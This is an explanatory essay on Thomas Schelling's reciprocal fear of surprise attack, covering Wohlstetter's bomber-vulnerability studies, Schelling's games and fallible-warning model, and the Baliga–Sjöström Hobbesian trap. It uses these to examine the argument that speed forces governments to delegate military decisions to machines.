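# Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the argument that speed forces delegation to machines

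## Surprise attack, warning time and the speed argument for delegation

In 1958 the American economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two armed sides that both prefer peace could still end up at war because each feared that the other would strike first. This problem in the theory of nuclear deterrence is known as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Schelling's question arose because bombers and missiles could destroy an enemy's weapons on the ground, and the side under attack might have only minutes to react. Strategists have argued ever since about how to deal with so little warning. People now use the same reasoning to argue for handing decisions to machines in missile defence, cyber defence and the race to build advanced artificial intelligence.

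That case, the speed argument for short, has five steps.

1. A rival can act faster than people can decide how to respond.
2. Acting late is very costly, perhaps fatal.
3. A machine can act in time.
4. So the machine must have authority to act without waiting for a person.
5. Every rival reasons the same way, so nobody can afford to hold back.

The first three steps are claims of fact, and any of them may be false in a given case. Even if all three are true, the fourth follows only with a further premise, usually unstated, that nobody can slow the rival down or make a late response less harmful. A government that loses little by waiting an hour has much less reason to care how fast its rival is. The fifth step helps make the first one true, because a rival that has handed its own decisions to machines will act faster than people can.

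*Delegation* here means giving a machine the authority to act without a person approving the particular act. A ship's crew delegates when it switches a gun to automatic and lets it fire at incoming missiles. A person is *in the loop* if the machine has to wait for approval of each action, like an officer who must press a key before each interceptor launches. The same officer is *on the loop* if the battery fires by itself and she can only watch and stop it. She can supervise the battery only if she has time to understand what it is doing and intervene, so an officer who needs ten seconds to understand it cannot supervise an engagement that ends in five.

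The concern that speed would force delegation predates the machines. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) warned that a limited nuclear war would move so swiftly and unpredictably that governments would have to delegate authority to local commanders. Giving subordinates authority in advance, in case leaders are out of reach or out of time, is called *predelegation*. For example, a general might have standing permission to fire nuclear artillery if he loses contact with the capital. Wohlstetter drew the opposite lesson from the one in step 4. He counted the need to delegate among the dangers of limited nuclear war, and recommended more spending on conventional forces so that the West would not have to rely on fighting one.

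### Bombers on open runways

In the 1950s American nuclear deterrence rested mainly on the bombers of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC). Albert Wohlstetter studied their vulnerability at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation under contract to the Air Force. When an Air Force magazine reprinted his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), its editor noted that he had directed RAND's work on strategic airpower and advised the American delegation at the Geneva conference on surprise attack.

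Wohlstetter thought that deterrence depends on the force a country would have left after being attacked. In his view, many politicians and commentators of the time overlooked this when they concluded that nuclear weapons had made a general war nearly impossible, since each side could ruin the other. A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them, such as a missile salvo against bombers parked at their base. A *second-strike force* consists of weapons able to survive such an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on a submarine hidden at sea. A country can own many bombs and still have no second-strike force if a first strike would destroy them all.

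The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten aircraft stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside the crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. Adding bases would not make the defender safe either, because a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that could destroy it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

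Bases overseas were worse off, because the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as it could at intercontinental range, with more than double the accuracy and little warning. SAC had used these bases because many of its bombers could not reach Soviet targets from the United States and return without help. The Air Force had seen the problem early in the decade, called many bombers home and kept the foreign bases chiefly for refuelling. But the United States was now arranging to station its first intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in Europe, where they would be exposed in the same way. Wohlstetter warned that a missile that sits close to the enemy and cannot survive an attack is useful mainly for striking first, so the enemy may feel threatened by it and launch the attack that it was supposed to deter.

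If both countries had forces like that, he wrote, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, each taking an extraordinary risk by holding fire. The opposite condition is *crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. Two countries have crisis stability when each has submarines that can retaliate whatever happens on land, at least as long as the submarines stay hidden.

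Two motives for striking first are easy to confuse. *Preemption* is attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. Soviet leaders would have been preempting if they had seen American bombers heading towards them and launched their own. *Prevention* is attacking when no attack is imminent, because one expects to be weaker later. The same leaders might have struck in a quiet year because they thought the Americans were pulling ahead. Warning time matters for preemption. A government considering prevention has months to decide, and faster machines give it no new reason to hurry.

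Surviving the attack was one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its target. The third hurdle matters for delegation because, although submarines and airborne bombers were good at surviving, an attacker might jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent the orders. So some of the pressure to delegate authority in advance came from the risk that a leader would decide in time but be unable to get the order through, which had little to do with the speed of human thought.

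### Less warning, and decisions that are harder to reverse

The first remedy for vulnerable bombers was to launch them faster. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) describes a 1956 RAND report in which Wohlstetter's group recommended sheltering and dispersing the aircraft, but held that getting them airborne within minutes of an alarm would protect them best. In 1957 a government panel known as the Gaither Committee proposed that SAC keep its bombers ready to take off in 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base. By October of that year the SAC commander, Thomas Power, was already putting up to a third of the force on fifteen-minute alert.

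A force that leaves at the first alarm depends heavily on its warning system, which can make two kinds of error. It can report an attack that isn't happening (a *false alarm*) or fail to report a real one (a *missed attack*). Schelling (1980), in a reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave the example of a radar operator who might mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. For a given system, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The RAND report openly acknowledged the consequence, in a line that Wilson quotes: "responding to ambiguous evidence means responding to false alarms."

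The report proposed a procedure called fail-safe. Bombers would take off on a serious but uncertain warning, fly to a set point, and turn back unless they received a specific order to go on. Wohlstetter compared this with having crews continue to their targets unless someone recalled them. Under that rule, a lone bomber with a broken radio could start a war after a false alarm, and he thought that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated alarms the chance of this would rapidly approach certainty. Under fail-safe, a bomber with a broken radio would turn back, which in a real attack would slightly reduce SAC's retaliation.

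Fail-safe shows that a quick reaction does not require a quick decision. Aircraft had to take off within minutes because the runway was under threat, and they could. Nobody had to choose war that quickly, because the flight gave leaders more time before they had to commit themselves. Steps 1 to 3 of the speed argument would have been true of the take-off, but step 4 would still have been false of the attack.

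It did not fully solve the problem. When Power briefed the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. Wilson writes that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly described a similar scenario that month, in which two bomber fleets, each launched as a precaution, would meet over the Arctic and each take the other as proof of an attack. Gromyko was relying on a press report that SAC had already sent out bombers in response to false radar signals. Wohlstetter called the report inaccurate and said such flights had taken place only as planned exercises. The scenario was possible even if the report was wrong, because one side could take the other's precaution as evidence of an attack, however harmless it seemed to those who ordered it.

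Intercontinental missiles cut the flight time between the two countries from hours to about half an hour. Wohlstetter judged that aircraft on ground alert behind a deep warning net would hold up well against a bomber raid, much less well against intercontinental missiles, and badly against missiles fired from the sea. Greater alertness could make up the difference only for a while.

Missiles also changed the decision on the defender's side. Nobody could recall one reliably after launch, so the two decisions that fail-safe had kept apart became one. Wohlstetter inferred that leaders would want much clearer evidence before firing a missile than before sending up a bomber, and would take longer over it. They would have less time and need more. (The early missiles were not even quick to fire. Their liquid oxygen could not stay in the tanks for long, and he judged them less ready than bombers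 on alert.)

A government in that position has two options. *Launch on warning* means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land, as when a president launches missiles from their silos because radar shows incoming warheads. *Ride-out* means absorbing an attack before deciding whether and how to retaliate, as when a government waits to learn what exploded and who sent it before signaling its submarines. Launch on warning saves weapons that the attack would destroy, but risks responding to a false alarm. Ride-out removes that risk, but is an option only for a government that expects some of its weapons to survive. Whether minutes are enough therefore depends partly on decisions about submarines and shelters that people make years before any alarm.

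### Schelling's question

Schelling was an economist at Yale who had written on bargaining, and RAND invited him for the summer of 1957. He wrote his paper in London in early 1958, while Parliament and the British press were arguing about accidents involving aircraft and bombs. Wilson notes that most theorists of deterrence were concerned with stopping a deliberate attack. Schelling thought a deliberate attack unlikely, given the harm it would do to both sides, and worried more about a war that neither wanted.

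In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through each side's fear of the other's fear, even if both sides calculated rationally. He analysed this first as a simple game and then with a model of fallible warning. In later work, he argued that if each side could count on its own forces surviving an attack and knew it could not destroy the other's, neither would be much tempted to strike first, and both would have "less need to react quickly to what might prove to be a false alarm." He reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack were worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of survival. The 200 safe bombers also do not need to be in the air within fifteen minutes.

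How much of this was Schelling's own is disputed. Wilson argues that Schelling took the idea of stability from the Keynesian economics he was trained in, and that Wohlstetter and others then attached it to plans for protecting bombers they had drawn up years earlier. Wilson may well be right about the history, but that does little to weaken the reasoning, because the gunfighter comparison supports protected forces without any of Schelling's equations.

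Schelling observed that someone acting on delegated authority may not be able to reproduce the decision that a president or a cabinet would have reached after consulting others. In "Meteors, Mischief, and War", a 1960 essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he insisted that accidents do not cause wars by themselves. People decide to go to war, sometimes prompted by an accident, so preventing war requires constraints on that decision as well as fewer accidents. Giving a machine authority to retaliate is one way to settle the decision in advance. Whether it constrains the decision in Schelling's sense depends on how the machine responds to a false alarm, such as one caused by a seagull.

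Schelling's account of the danger rests on four conditions: striking first brings an advantage, neither side can rule out an attack, warning systems can make mistakes, and waiting for certainty may destroy the ability to respond. The speed argument relies on something like the fourth. The first two may or may not hold, depending on the weapon and the rival. The third counts against delegation, since a machine that responds to every warning at once will also respond to false ones. Schelling thought governments could change the fourth condition by building forces that did not have to respond at once, while proponents of the speed argument take it as fixed. It is therefore unclear whether the speed argument repeats Schelling's reasoning or borrows his alarming conclusion without the conditions that produced it.

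## Schelling's game: when fear of attack makes both sides attack

Schelling's paper on surprise attack, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would be happy to leave, and the householder would be happy to see him go. But the burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think the householder expects *him* to shoot, which is just as alarming, and each can keep guessing what the other thinks.

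The same problem can arise between people who are not enemies. Business partners face it if each could run off with the joint funds and each suspects that the other has thought of it. Members of a gang face it when the police are closing in. They may kill one of their own to stop him from talking, and he may talk because he expects them to kill him.

Schelling granted that people may explode simply because they sense that a situation is explosive. But he wanted to show that fear could feed on itself in a stricter case, in which the logic would trap two players who calculated correctly and understood their predicament.

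### A chain of suspicions with nothing to generate it

One way to write the problem down is as a list of probabilities. P1 is the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, P2 the chance that he thinks the householder really wants to, P3 the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does, and so on without end. The overall chance that he shoots is then

1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)(1 − P3)…

Schelling rejected this because it has no rule for generating the terms. Each is a separate guess, and a person can add only as many as he has the time and stamina to think up. He cannot derive the later terms from the first few, yet the answer depends heavily on the later ones. If every term is 0.1, the total approaches certainty as terms are added. If P1 is 0.1 and each later term is half the one before, the total settles at about 0.19. Schelling needed a game with a few fixed numbers, in which each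 side's expectations would follow from the other's.

### The condition for peace

In Schelling's game, two sides each choose to attack or hold back. These are the payoffs to one side, and the other side's are the mirror image.

| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Hold back** | −0.5 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Striking first is worth *h*, here 0.5, and a side that holds back while the other strikes loses the same amount.

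Schelling made two assumptions about behaviour. The first is that both sides hold back if they can both see that doing so together is best for both. The second is that each side still has some probability, P, of attacking "irrationally" after it has chosen not to. He didn't specify whether P stood for madness, a hidden preference for war, or a mistake that sends off the bombers. Both sides know both values of P. Schelling wanted to see how much additional fear would grow out of one openly known risk, though this setup may look like assuming the problem away.

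Suppose the other side chooses to hold back but will attack anyway with probability P. A side that holds back gets 1 if nothing happens and −*h* if the attack comes, which averages (1 − P) − P*h*. A side that attacks gets *h* if the other was really holding back and 0 if both attack, which averages (1 − P)*h*. Holding back is better when

(1 − P) − P*h* > (1 − P)*h*

The P*h* terms cancel, leaving P < 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, each side can tolerate any risk below one half. A side's own P does not affect this comparison, because an attack it launches by mistake happens whatever it decides.

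The limit of one half comes from the payoffs Schelling picked. Under his general rule, a side holds back as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. In his example both losses are 0.5, so the odds can rise to even. If the loss from a surprise attack were 5, the odds would have to stay below one to ten, and a risk of about 9 per cent would be enough to trigger an attack.

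He worked through three cases. The payoffs below include each side's own chance of attacking irrationally and assume the other side chooses to hold back.

| Chance of irrational attack | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each side | 0.64 | 0.4 | Both hold back |
| 0.8 for each side | 0.04 | 0.1 | Both attack |
| 0.2 for one side (its payoffs) | −0.14 | 0.1 | Both attack |
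| 0.8 for the other (its payoffs) | 0.46 | 0.4 | Both attack |

If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back. The chance that at least one attacks irrationally is still 36 per cent, but fear doesn't increase it. If the chance is 0.8 on each side, both choose to attack and each gets 0, which is worse than the 0.04 each would get if both held back. This second case is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by taking the harmful option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither took it.

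In the lopsided case in the last two rows, the erratic side, with its 0.8, would rather hold back. But waiting is too risky for the steadier side, so it attacks, and the erratic side, knowing this, attacks too. So a government that becomes more likely to attack by mistake, perhaps because it has given someone or something authority to fire without approval, also gives its rival a reason to attack on purpose.

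### All or nothing

In this game, fear adds nothing to the risk of war until either side's P passes the limit, and then both sides are certain to attack. With Schelling's payoffs, raising both values of P from 0.2 to 0.4 adds only irrational attacks, whereas raising one of them from 0.49 to 0.51 makes war certain.

The burglar and the householder are in the same position. If both know how likely each is to shoot out of sheer preference, they don't need to consider what each suspects about the other's suspicions. Either that risk alone is enough to make one of them shoot, or they have nothing to fear beyond it.

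Schelling got the same result when he let the sides take turns, each with some chance of attacking irrationally at every move. Small risks add up over the turns, so a 5 per cent risk per turn brings the total above one half at the fourteenth. If a side can see at the start that the total will pass the limit, whoever moves first attacks at once. Otherwise neither side chooses to attack. A long crisis can therefore be more dangerous than a short one, but again not because each side's suspicion increases the other's.

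Accounts of the paper often omit this result. Wilson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis crediting Schelling with a "single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma", which describes the game only when the risks are high. Wilson treats the game as a failure that Schelling abandoned when it did not produce the spiral he had described in words. Wilson is right about the spiral, but Schelling did not abandon the game, since its condition for peace reappears in the model of fallible warning he built next.

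Schelling saw several ways the chance of attack could grow gradually. One was nervousness, since each man's fright can make his trigger finger less steady, which frightens the other. Another was a warning system that a government can make more or less sensitive. He also suggested a body that decides by vote, whose members have different thresholds for supporting an attack. Who is absent on the day is partly a matter of chance, so a rise in the danger from abroad makes a majority for war somewhat more likely. Each member still makes an all-or-nothing choice, and the gradual response comes from the differences among them.

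### Two padlocks

A side whose rival is too likely to attack irrationally may be able to keep the peace by weakening itself. Schelling showed this with a steadier side whose probability of attacking irrationally, P, is 0.2 and an erratic side whose P is 0.6. The steadier side's expected payoff is 0.12 if both choose to hold back and 0.2 if it alone chooses to attack. It therefore attacks, the other side anticipates this and attacks too, and both get 0.

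Now suppose the steadier side could not surprise its rival, so that attacking alone is worth 0 instead of 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.08 and attacking is worth 0. The steadier side holds back, the erratic side knows that it will, and neither chooses war. Losing the advantage of surprise has raised the steadier side's payoff from 0 to 0.08.

This can work even for sides that would rather win a war than keep the peace. If a successful surprise attack is worth 1.2, peace is worth 1, and surprise always succeeds, each side wants to attack and both end up with 0. But if surprise succeeds only half the time, attacking a side that is holding back is worth only 0.6, and peace holds as long as each side's P is below 0.4.

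Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both have one. The military equivalent is to pay for improvements to the enemy's alert system, or to reduce one's own ability to attack by surprise. The other side has to see either measure, since the benefit comes from what it knows. In this game the steadier side gains by giving up a capability without asking for anything in return, whereas the fifth step of the speed argument was that nobody can safely hold back while rivals press on.

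### How fear spreads when nobody knows the opponent

Schelling's players know exactly how dangerous their opponent is. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström dropped that assumption and found the spiral that his first game had not produced. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), each side chooses whether to build new weapons. *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) gives a simpler version that covers aggressive acts in general.

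Two leaders each choose between an aggressive act and a peaceful one. Aggression lowers a leader's payoff by an amount *c*, through money, conscience or political trouble, and only he knows his own *c*. If both choose peace, each gets 0. A leader who attacks a peaceful opponent gets μ − *c*. A leader who stays peaceful while the other attacks loses *d*. If both attack, each loses his own *c*. The two values of *c* are independent, and both leaders know the range they come from.

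Let *c* be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and set μ at 5 and *d* at 120. A leader whose cost is below 5 attacks no matter what he expects the other to do. These committed hawks make up 5 per cent of possible leaders. Everyone else would prefer peace if he could trust his opponent not to attack.

If a leader whose cost is 8 holds back, he has a 5 per cent chance of meeting a committed hawk and losing 120, an average loss of 6. If he attacks, his average loss is 3.25, so he attacks. So does every other leader with a cost below 10.75. About 11 per cent of possible opponents will now attack, which is enough to make every leader with a cost up to 17 attack too. The share of attackers then rises in successive rounds to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 per cent, although 95 per cent of leaders wanted peace. This is the only equilibrium of the game (the only set of choices in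 which each is the best reply to the other).

The fear spreads to everyone because even the most peaceful leader, with a cost of 100, would rather attack than lose 120. If *d* is below 100, some leaders will never attack, and the spiral stops partway.

| Loss from holding back while the other attacks (*d*) | Share of committed hawks | Share who attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 11% |
| 80 | 5% | 20% |
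| 95 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 or more | 5% | 100% |

This is the gradual multiplication that Schelling's game lacked. The share who attack equals the share of committed hawks times 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is (*d* − μ)/100 in this example. The multiplier in Keynesian economics, which Schelling trained in, has the same form.

The table also shows the effect of Schelling's preferred remedy, which is for governments to protect their forces so that they lose less if they wait while the other side strikes. Cutting this loss, *d*, from 95 to 60 lowers the share who attack from a half to about a ninth, without making anybody less hostile or giving anybody more time. Neither this model nor Schelling's game represents time, so a faster rival matters in them only if its speed raises the gain from striking first or the loss from waiting.

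The result depends on how the leaders' costs are distributed. In their 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström showed that, when committed hawks are very rare, fear spreads to every leader only if the share of leaders with costs of *c* or less is at least *c*/*d*, for every value of *c*. With *d* at 120, at least a quarter of leaders must have costs of 30 or less, and at least half must have costs of 60 or less. If instead 5 per cent are committed hawks and everybody else has a cost above 30, the spiral never starts, because the hawks frighten only leaders with costs below 10.75 and none of the others has a cost that low. Baliga and Sjöström note that a few greedy states could not set off a spiral in an earlier model by Andrew Kydd because it had only greedy states and peaceful ones. The mathematics does not show whether real governments span the range between these two types.

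### What talking changes

Suppose the two leaders can exchange messages before they act. Economists call these messages *cheap talk* because they bind nobody and don't directly affect the payoffs. Cheap talk seems useless here because every leader wants his opponent to be peaceful, whatever he plans to do himself. Every leader should therefore claim to be a dove, and nobody should believe him.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way to avoid this. Each leader says either "hawk" or "dove". The toughest leaders say "dove" to deceive the opponent, then attack. The most peaceful also say "dove", and mean it. Leaders in between say "hawk", which gives them less chance of calming the opponent but lets them know what he will do. If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each knows that the other is not one of the toughest leaders, who would have said "dove". If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both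 attack. If both say "dove", the peaceful leaders hold back and risk being attacked.

It works because the in-between leaders have separated themselves from the doves, which leaves the kind of gap that stops the spiral. For the example above, with *d* at 120, the equations give about 21 per cent of leaders in the tough group, 15 per cent in the middle and 64 per cent in the peaceful group. The chance that both leaders hold back rises from zero to about 43 per cent.

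Baliga and Sjöström stress that the chance of peace approaches certainty as committed hawks become rarer. In this example it rises slowly, to about 64 per cent when one leader in a hundred is a committed hawk and 85 per cent when one in a thousand is. There is also no guarantee that leaders will use the messages this way. If they expect each other to ignore the messages, everybody attacks as before.

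The historical examples illustrate the groups but do not test the theory. Hitler is the example of a false dove, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Ronald Reagan is the example of a hawk, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later reached arms control agreements with it.

Talk can also do harm. In another version of the model, an extremist in one country wants his own leader to attack and knows how peaceful that leader is. He makes a provocative public gesture only when it will tip his leader into attacking. The other country's leader understands this and responds to the gesture by preparing to attack, which gives the first leader a reason to attack. Even the extremist's silence can cause alarm, because it may mean that his leader was going to attack anyway. Both leaders would be better off without him, but neither can safely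 ignore him while the other is paying attention to him.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013) are less hopeful about diplomacy. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, they found that in many situations countries cannot cooperate even if they communicate before acting. In their model, even minor misperceptions can prevent cooperation.

### What the models take for granted

Schelling's all-or-nothing result depends on his assumption that both sides will choose peace when peace is best for both. In his payoff table, attacking is also the best reply to an attack, so the payoffs alone don't rule out war between two sides that each expect it. With P at 0.2, a side should attack if it thinks the chance that the other will *choose* to attack is above 37.5 per cent. Schelling's assumption sets that chance at zero as long as the known risks are low enough. He thought this was a modest assumption to make about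 rational players, though he admitted it was questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. But the burglar is afraid because he doubts what the other side will choose, so the assumption removes much of the fear the game was supposed to study.

Baliga and Sjöström restore that doubt, but their model requires a great deal of reasoning from the leaders. In the example, the most peaceful leader attacks only after following nine rounds of inference about what others will do, and trusting that his opponent has followed them too. A leader with a cost of 80 who stopped after three rounds would expect about a quarter of opponents to attack, and would hold back. Jervis had argued that spirals happen partly because the people in them do not understand them. In this model, leaders attack because they do understand the spiral, and they might keep the peace if they understood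 it a little less.

Alexander Field made a related claim that deterrence worked in the Cold War because people are human, not because they are entirely rational, according to *Explaining the Long Peace*, a reply to him. He supported this with inconsistencies he found in Schelling. *Explaining the Long Peace* objects that we should reject an inconsistent or inaccurate theory whether or not it uses game theory. This is a reasonable defence of game theory, but it does not show that leaders reason as these models require.

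Political scientists have also questioned whether an advantage in striking first, or mutual suspicion, is enough to produce war. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that stay completely stable despite an advantage in striking first, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability. Schelling's own game is a simple example when *h* is 0.5 and the risks are low. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that it is not enough to say that states without a higher authority grow suspicious of one another and spiral into conflict. Baliga and Sjöström do show how suspicion can lead to conflict, but only when aggression by one side makes the other more inclined to attack. They point out that if aggression made the other side back down instead, uncertainty could promote peace by restraining greed.

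They are also cautious about how far communication would help in war itself. If the advantage of striking first is large, a leader may want to attack even an opponent he knows to be peaceful, and then no message will help. They add that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system, because a radar operator can still report a flock of birds as bombers even when the two leaders believe each other's assurances.

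## Schelling's second model: warning systems that can be wrong

Fear did not build up gradually in Schelling's first game because each side made a yes-or-no choice. It can build up only if each side's chance of attacking can rise a little at a time. Schelling gave ordinary nervousness as one example of how this happens.

If the householder and the burglar shoot from fright rather than calculation, each becomes more likely to shoot as the other becomes more likely to. A pair of equations can describe how each man's nervousness depends on the other's. Unlike the game, these equations produce the spiral.

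But neither man in these equations decides anything. Schelling said that such a theory would be about physiology, and he wanted to know whether people who reasoned correctly could fall into the same spiral. The equations also leave out the opposite mistake, failing to shoot when one should. If the burglar may have forgotten to load his gun, and both men know it, the encounter becomes less dangerous.

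### An alarm with an adjustable setting

Schelling found the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness" in the warning system. *R* is the chance that the system recognises a real attack in time to prevent surprise, and *B* is the chance that its owner attacks because of a false alarm. With the same equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so *B* rises with *R*.

In this model, the government chooses how much evidence of an attack is enough to act on, and that threshold determines its chance of going to war by mistake. It never has to choose war itself. The spiral then has four steps.

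1. One side comes to think that an attack is more likely.
2. It accepts weaker evidence of an attack, so its R rises and its B rises too.
3. Its rival now faces a greater chance of a mistaken attack.
4. The rival loosens its own criterion for the same reason, which gives the first side more to fear.

Schelling assumed that each side observes its rival's current R and B, treats them as fixed and picks the best setting for itself. The payoffs are those of the first game, with *h* again the value of a successful surprise attack, except that an attack is worth 0 to both sides if the victim's warning system recognises it. A side should then keep loosening its criterion until

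f′(R) = Ph(1 − B) / [(1 − P)(1 − h(1 − R₂)) − Ph(1 − R)]

On the left, f′(R) is the increase in B for a small increase in R. P is the total chance that the rival will attack, for whatever reason, and R₂ is the rival's R. The right-hand side is the largest increase in false alarms worth accepting for slightly better recognition. It is near zero when P is tiny and rises with P, so fear makes a rational side loosen its criterion.

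As in the first game, a side's own chance of attacking for other reasons, such as madness, does not affect its choice.

A side can instead respond to a jumpier rival by becoming more careful. A rival with a more sensitive alarm is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would leave the attacker worse off. Schelling noted that this can outweigh the added fear.

### Where the spiral stops

Whether the spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. A side's *reaction slope* is the amount its B rises for each unit rise in the other side's B. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome is that the product of the two slopes is less than 1. Each round of increases in B is then smaller than the one before, and both values settle.

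Suppose, in an example that is not Schelling's, that each side sets its B at 0.01 plus *s* times the rival's B. The 0.01 is the risk it would run if its rival never made a mistake, and *s* is its reaction slope.

| Slope on each side (*s*) | Product of the slopes | B on each side settles at | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4% |
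| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | no level | – |

If *s* is 0.5 and both start at 0.01, the next values are 0.015 and 0.0175, and they nearly stop changing after a few rounds. If *s* is 0.9, the values rise to 0.019, 0.027 and 0.034, and take about twenty rounds to get close to 0.10. If *s* is 1.1, they keep growing. In Schelling's full model, B rises sharply as the rival's chance of attacking nears the limit from his first game, past which a side prefers to attack on purpose.

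The condition applies to the product of the slopes, so one side can overreact if the other is calm enough. With slopes of 1.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.75, and the two values of B settle at 0.10 and 0.06. The calm side still has six times the risk it would face against a rival that never made mistakes.

"Stable" here means that the two sides return to the same level of risk after a disturbance, even though that level may be very high. Schelling described a graph of the two sides' reactions but did not draw it, so Wilson solved the equations and drew one. With his illustrative numbers, the system had a stable equilibrium even though neither side's chance of a mistaken attack could fall below 40 per cent.

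### Why both sides choose the sensitive setting

The two sides also settle at a level that is worse for both than one they could have reached together. Suppose each has a warning system with two settings. The strict setting detects half of all attacks and gives the side using it a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. The sensitive setting detects 90 per cent of attacks but raises that chance to 2 per cent. Each side also has a 3 per cent chance of attacking for some other reason, and *h* is 1. Schelling's formula then gives one side these payoffs.

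| | Rival uses strict setting | Rival uses sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict setting** | 0.939 | 0.900 |
| **Sensitive setting** | 0.942 | 0.904 |

The sensitive setting is better whatever the rival does, so both sides choose it and each gets 0.904 instead of 0.939. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but now the harmful option is a more sensitive alarm. The chance that a false alarm leads at least one side to attack rises from 0.2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

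Either of two changes would remove the dilemma. If the chance of attack for other reasons were 1 per cent, each side would do better with the strict setting whatever its rival did. The same is true at 3 per cent if both sides have protected their forces so that a surprise attack helps the attacker and harms the victim half as much (*h* = 0.5). A missed attack then does too little harm to justify acting on weak evidence.

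Schelling also concluded that if both sides are equally likely to attack for reasons other than a warning, and any bargain has to give them identical systems, the best bargain is for neither side to have a warning system. Surprise is then as likely to help a side as to hurt it, so recognising attacks brings no net benefit and false alarms only do harm.

This depends on the assumption that the attacker gains exactly as much from surprise as the victim loses, which is hard to believe of a nuclear war. Schelling also noted exceptions. The steadier of two unequal rivals may want some warning, and if *h* is above 1, both need it, because without it an unannounced attack would be worth more than peace. The threat of attack by a third country would also make both less willing to give up their alarms. He compared this to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building, who would be safer if both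 were slower to shoot but also have burglars to worry about.

### A rule that nobody can inspect

Rivals who understood the dilemma might agree to use the strict setting, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other had kept its word. An inspector can count radars, and might be able to confirm that a country has no warning system at all. But the setting is a rule for a future emergency, such as how long commanders will wait to be sure, and an inspector can't observe that. The first evidence that one side has broken the agreement may be a war, when it is too late to enforce it.

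Schelling therefore preferred agreements about things each side could see. These were the measures from his padlock comparison, namely better alert systems and forces less able to attack by surprise.

A machine-learning detector, a program that learns to recognise something from examples, makes the problem of inspection worse. It usually produces a score, and its operators choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Once the inspectors leave, the operators can change that threshold within seconds.

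Part of the rule also comes from the training examples, and even the system's owner may not know that part. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), detectors learned from human labels. When the target made up 20 per cent rather than 50 per cent of the known examples shown to the labellers, the detectors missed it significantly more often and raised slightly fewer false alarms. No country has records of a large nuclear attack on itself, so anyone training a detector to recognise one would have to decide how many simulated attacks to include. That decision could shift R and B even if nobody changed the alarm threshold.

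*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) gives a more detailed example from radio astronomy, a neural network that searched telescope data for signals from alien technology. One kind of artificial interference set it off 63 per cent of the time when faint but only 2 per cent when strong. Genuine signals of similar shape set it off in the same narrow range of strength, so any setting that caught the faint ones also let in faint interference. The network may have learned to treat brightness as a sign of interference, a rule nobody had chosen. The result comes from a single training run with simplified signals and may not carry over to missile warning, but it suggests that learning from examples will not by itself remove the trade-off between R and B.

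### Improvements that make both sides less safe

Better equipment can reduce both kinds of error, but Schelling warned that agreeing on it is not always safe, because some improvements would be "perverse innovations" that lead both sides to more false alarms.

Suppose two rivals have the alarms described above, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for other reasons. Both use the strict setting. Engineers then improve the sensitive setting, cutting its chance of a mistaken attack from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and leave the strict setting unchanged. The new system is at least as good as the old one at either setting. But the sensitive setting now carries so little risk of a mistaken attack that each side prefers it whatever the other does. Both switch, so each side's risk of attacking by mistake rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and each side's payoff falls from 0.978 to 0.970.

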